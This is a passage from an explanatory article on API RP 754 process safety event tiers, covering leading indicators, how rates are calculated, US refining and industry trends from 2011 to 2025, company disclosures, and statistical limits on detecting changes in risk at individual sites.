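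Targets can also lead to underreporting if people expect trouble for reporting bad results. CCPS's 2013 *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey* found that a few companies had sites where a past link between reporting and discipline may have discouraged reports. If a manager's bonus depends on having fewer near misses, the easiest way to meet the target is to record fewer of them. A target for investigating reports promptly is therefore safer than one for reducing their number.

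Companies can also track too many indicators. The survey's respondents each used between 3 and 28 leading indicators, and some warned that having too many made it harder for executives to understand the information and choose improvements.

### The dispute over common definitions

In its 2012 evaluation of the first edition, the CSB objected that API had not standardized Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators or expressed them as rates. The board concluded that the indicators would be useful only at individual sites and would do little to improve the industry as a whole. When Gomez presented the evaluation at the CSB hearing, he compared indicators to school grades, saying that an A on one site's scale might be a C minus on another's.

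The board also found the public reporting duties for these tiers weak and vague. Under the first edition, a site could choose whether to share its Tier 3 and Tier 4 information with the local community. The board also wanted mandatory wording, like that in ANSI's standard for occupational health and safety management systems, to protect employees and managers from reprisals when they report near misses or insist on repairs.

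API answered the first objection by pointing to the variety of plants that use RP 754. Some only blend liquids, while others run reactions that release large amounts of heat, so they need different barriers. CCPS also considers Tiers 3 and 4 too site-specific to compare between plants. In the tank example, the number of high-level alarms depends on where each terminal sets them. A terminal that sets them lower could have more alarms and still be safer, because it has more time to respond.

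The argument is weaker for some Tier 4 measures. Most plants have overdue inspections and action items, and CCPS already publishes formulas for them. In the CCPS survey, some companies also reported that their own sites interpreted the same indicator differently. Of the 25 companies that answered a question about the meaning of "challenges to safety systems", 15 thought the existing guidance was sufficient and seven wanted more.

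Differences between plants also leave the other two objections unanswered. A site could publish its own trend without inviting comparison with other sites, and CCPS accepts that sites may report both tiers locally. Protection from reprisals matters even if the figures are not shared outside the site, because Tier 3 depends heavily on what workers are willing to report.

### Whether the lower tiers predict releases

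The case for Tiers 3 and 4 rests on the idea that weak barriers lead to releases. This is plausible for any single barrier, such as a tank's level alarm, but it does not show which indicators give useful warning or how far ahead. Gomez told the CSB hearing that the agency wanted to test which indicators were "real predictors", using the data then beginning to accumulate.

The CCPS survey provides weaker evidence. CCPS asked its member companies which leading indicators they used and which they found most effective. Of the 43 that responded, 41 used leading indicators, and 31 gave views on effectiveness. They favored following up on actions such as audit findings and overdue inspections, learning from near misses and demands on safety systems, and showing senior managers the most relevant measures. One company reported strong improvement from monitoring its work permit audits.

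These are the companies' own judgments. CCPS described the industry as still "experimenting and discovering" which indicators were most valuable. A company might rate an indicator highly because it prompts managers to act, whether or not it predicts releases. The survey did not compare the indicators with each company's later Tier 1 and Tier 2 events.

A single site may have too few serious events for such a comparison to reveal a pattern. A large company could pool data from many similar plants if they all used identical definitions for several years, then check whether plants with more trips or overdue tests later had more releases. It would also have to account for differences in reporting, since a plant that records its near misses conscientiously could otherwise look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

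## Calculating, reporting and reading the event rates

A large refinery will usually have more releases than a small one, so companies convert their counts into rates. Under the third edition of RP 754 (2021), a company calculates a separate rate for each of the top two tiers:

Event rate = (number of events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000 or 1,000,000

The smaller multiplier, 200,000, is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. API tells companies to use the same multiplier for event rates as for injury rates. Multiplying a rate per 200,000 hours by five converts it to a rate per million. US refiners had 0.0574 Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours in 2025, or 0.287 per million.

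### What counts as an hour

The total hours include those worked by employees, contractors and subcontractors, but not those worked on major construction projects. A big project can involve more hours than the plant's normal work, so counting them would make the rate look lower while the project lasted. In 2012 the CSB praised the inclusion of contractors, who can make up half the workforce and often work during startups and shutdowns, when the risk is high.

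API chose hours because companies already record them, they have some relevance to harm, and they suit many kinds of plant. It decided that hours balanced these needs better than alternatives such as throughput (the amount of material a plant processes) and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index (a hazard score for process units).

Because the event rate depends on hours worked, it can change when the hazard does not. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), another trade association, publishes hours alongside its event counts. Between 2019 and 2021, its reported refinery hours fell from 335 million to 250 million. Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 96, yet the rate rose from 0.0608 to 0.0768 per 200,000 hours. Automating jobs at a plant can also raise the rate by reducing hours worked.

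To calculate a combined rate for several sites, a company adds up all the events and all the hours before dividing. If one site has one event in 4 million hours and another has one in 500,000 hours, their rates are 0.05 and 0.40 per 200,000 hours. The correct combined rate is two events in 4.5 million hours, or 0.089 per 200,000 hours, whereas averaging the two site rates would give 0.225.

### US refining since 2011

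Companies send API their figures for the previous year in the first quarter, and API publishes only industry totals. Rates in this table are per 200,000 hours:

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2013 | 80 | 100 | 0.0711 | 315 | 0.2240 |
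| 2014 | 85 | 118 | 0.0782 | 319 | 0.2114 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 260 | 0.1695 |
| 2017 | 92 | 101 | 0.0716 | 253 | 0.1794 |
| 2018 | 100 | 91 | 0.0560 | 281 | 0.1728 |
| 2019 | 99 | 102 | 0.0608 | 264 | 0.1574 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2021 | 96 | 96 | 0.0770 | 219 | 0.1756 |
| 2022 | 95 | 92 | 0.0682 | 233 | 0.1728 |
| 2023 | 96 | 85 | 0.0604 | 211 | 0.1500 |
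| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

For 2011, API gives a Tier 2 rate of 0.2861 in its table and 0.2681 in its chart. The event counts imply about 268 million hours and a rate of 0.2681, so two digits in the table appear to be swapped.

Work hours were almost the same in 2025 as in 2011, and Tier 1 events had fallen by 53%. However, the two years cover different sets of plants, with API's figures covering refineries with 80% of US capacity in 2011 and 94% in 2025. AFPM's 2011 figures cover 92% of capacity and include 225 Tier 1 events, a rate of 0.1553. The two series agree closely from 2018 on, so API's figures may understate how far the rate fell in the early years.

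API discourages comparisons between single years because there are few refineries and the events are rare. It prefers a rolling five-year average, which it says has fallen by 33% for Tier 1 and 34% for Tier 2 since 2012. But the 2012 average covers only 2011 and 2012, and 2011 was the worst year in the series. The falls are 26% and 28% when measured from 2015, the first year with a full five-year average.

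Consecutive rolling averages share four of their five years, so periods that do not overlap give a clearer picture:

| Period | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 636 | 0.0882 | 1,598 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 463 | 0.0606 | 1,240 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 440 | 0.0655 | 1,079 | 0.1605 |

US refiners' Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates both fell by more than a quarter between the first two periods, far more than chance would explain. Since then, the Tier 2 rate has barely changed, and the Tier 1 rate has risen by 8%, which is small enough to be chance. The refiners therefore made their measurable progress before about 2020.

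### How much of the decline comes from changed criteria

Tier 1 events fell from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016, the steepest fall since 2012. In April 2016, the second edition of RP 754 moved fires and explosions that caused $25,000 to $100,000 of damage from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

If this change explained the whole drop, it would have added 63 events to Tier 2. But Tier 2 fell from 290 to 260, so its other events would have had to fall by 93, or nearly a third, in the same year. The combined total also fell, from 437 to 344, which the higher threshold cannot explain.

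Starting from 2015 also exaggerates the drop, because refiners reported only 100 to 118 Tier 1 events in each of the three previous years. Comparing 2012–2015 with 2016–2019 reduces this problem, and on that comparison the Tier 1 rate fell by 25% and the Tier 2 rate by 20%. If many fires had changed tiers, Tier 1's share of all events should have shrunk noticeably, but it fell only from 27.5% to 26.3%.

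The higher fire threshold therefore probably explains a small part of the decline. This is not certain, because the second edition also made some criteria stricter, including the indoor thresholds, and the extra events counted as a result could have hidden part of the effect. The number of fires that caused between $25,000 and $100,000 of damage would settle the question, but API's totals do not show it.

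The third edition moved some acid and base releases out of Tier 1 in 2021, but Tier 1 events still rose that year, from 85 to 96. The rate rose by a larger percentage because refiners reported fewer work hours.

### Oil and gas production, and chemicals

IOGP collects the same two tiers for drilling and production and expresses them per million hours. For 2024, IOGP (2026) lists 188 Tier 1 and 725 Tier 2 events from 48 companies, with rates of 0.08 and 0.29, down from 0.14 and 0.44 in 2015. Tom Frost (2026), IOGP's safety director, reported in *Safety Directorate Reflections* that the Tier 1 rate was flat in 2025 and the Tier 2 rate rose. A fire during maintenance killed four people that year, and six other process safety events killed one person each.

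IOGP's totals and rates do not cover exactly the same events. The 2024 Tier 2 rate uses only 638 of the 725 events, because IOGP leaves out companies that did not report their drilling and production hours separately. IOGP also excludes events caused by sabotage, which numbered 22 in Tier 1 in 2023 and six in 2024. Three more fatal Tier 1 events in 2024 are missing from the main totals because the companies involved took part only in IOGP's separate survey of injuries. Participation is voluntary, and IOGP (2026) cautions that the data may not represent the whole industry.

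On the same basis, the US refining rate for Tier 1 events in 2024 was 0.33 per million hours, about four times IOGP's figure. Because the work is different, this does not show that a refinery is four times as dangerous as an oil field. A drilling crew can add many hours to the total without operating anything like a refinery's network of pipes and vessels.

AFPM recorded 72 Tier 1 events at petrochemical plants in 2022, a rate of 0.0672 per 200,000 hours worked, close to the refining rate of 0.0682. *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, reports a 24% reduction in Tier 1 events since 2017. It gives no counts or hours, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction reflects fewer hours worked or a change in membership.

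ACC also classes 88% of its members' Tier 1 events as low severity, meaning a severity weight of 0 to 3 out of 135. Under the third edition, an injury that keeps a worker off work scores 3 points, so a low-severity event can involve a serious burn.

### What companies publish

The figures that BP, ExxonMobil and Shell give investors are hard to compare. BP's *Sustainability Report 2025* gives counts for both Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, which together fell from 38 in 2024 to 27 in 2025. Tier 1 events rose from three to five, while Tier 2 events fell from 35 to 22. BP leaves out several recently acquired businesses, including Archaea Energy and TravelCenters of America, because it is still bringing their safety reporting into its own system.

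A one-year change of this size is weak evidence of a change in risk. If BP's underlying risk had stayed the same, two years with 65 events in total would differ by 11 or more about a fifth of the time. The fall from 62 events in 2021 to 27 in 2025, highlighted in Drilling Contractor's *Environment, Social and Governance* (2026), is stronger evidence because it is too large to put down to chance. It could still partly reflect changes in what BP owns and operates.

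BP also links the figures to pay. According to its *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2025*, the annual bonus scorecard includes Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, and the 2025 result was between target and maximum. BP then reduced the overall score from 1.63 to 1.59 out of 2.00 because of deaths during the year. BP's explanation refers to the total number of events, which suggests that the scorecard weights the two tiers equally. If so, the increase in Tier 1 events did not prevent a better result.

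ExxonMobil publishes only Tier 1 counts, although its *Enhancing process safety* (2026) describes tracking Tiers 1 to 3 internally. Its *Metrics and data* (2026) lists 44 Tier 1 events in 2021, 55 in both 2022 and 2023, 61 in 2024 and 69 in 2025. The figures cover only assets that the company operates, and it may revise past years. They include two acquired oil producers, Denbury from March 2024 and Pioneer from January 2025, so the acquisitions may account for some of the recent increase.

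The same page gives injury rates per 200,000 hours but no rate for Tier 1 events. The number of deaths and the fatality rate imply about 375 million hours worked in 2022 and 333 million in 2025, so the Tier 1 rate would have risen from about 0.03 to 0.04 per 200,000 hours. These figures are rough because the company rounds its fatality rate and the hours may include construction work that RP 754 excludes. Still, more hours do not seem to explain the increase in Tier 1 events.

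In MarketBeat's *Shell Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, reports 30% fewer process safety incidents in 2025 than in 2024. How meaningful that drop is depends on the number of incidents. It could easily be chance if the count fell from 20 to 14, but not if it fell from 200 to 140.

Voluntary reporting standards use different measures for these events. GRI 11, the Global Reporting Initiative's standard for oil and gas companies, uses the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events by business activity, while the refining standard from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board uses rates. ExxonMobil drew on the 2025 guidance from API, IOGP and the industry association Ipieca when choosing what to publish.

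### The CSB's statistical objection

In 2012, the CSB doubted that most sites would have enough Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to measure, and it criticized API for not addressing statistical validity at all. Gomez told the CSB's hearing that a statistician working for the agency expected one or two Tier 1 events a year at a refinery with 2,000 workers, including contractors. About 80% of US refineries were smaller. At many sites, the figures could reliably show only changes at least as large as a doubling of the event rate.

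A site with 2,000 workers logs about 4 million hours a year. At the industry's 2025 rate, it would average 4,000,000 ÷ 200,000 × 0.0574 = 1.15 Tier 1 events a year, which matches the statistician's estimate. The 92 refineries in API's 2025 data averaged fewer, at 0.84 each.

If events occur independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events in a year as λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the average number per year. With an average of 1.15, the site has no Tier 1 events in about 32% of years. If that average doubles, it still has none in 10% of years, so a year without Tier 1 events is weak evidence that a site is safe.

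Now suppose managers investigate whenever the count reaches a set alarm level. A low level produces false alarms, and a high one misses real deterioration:

| What the site counts | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm if risk is unchanged | Chance of an alarm if risk has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, one year | 4 or more | 3% | 20% |
| Tier 1, one year | 3 or more | 11% | 40% |
| Tier 1 and Tier 2, one year | 8 or more | 4% | 51% |
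| Tier 1, five years | 11 or more | 3% | 60% |

With an alarm level of four, the site misses a doubled risk in four years out of five. Adding Tier 2 events reduces this to about half the time, provided that both kinds of event become more frequent together. The CSB's objection therefore holds for a site of this size and is stronger for smaller ones. Real events can also cluster, for example when one corrosion problem causes several leaks, which makes the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

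API uses a five-year average because events are rare. This works well for the industry as a whole, where 440 Tier 1 events in five years give a rate with a margin of error of about 9% either way. At a site with 2,000 workers, only about six events would be expected in the same period, so the margin would be about 80%.

Averaging also delays the warning. The 60% in the table applies if the risk was double for all five years. If it doubled only in the latest year, the five-year count would have about a 9% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 20% for that year's count alone.
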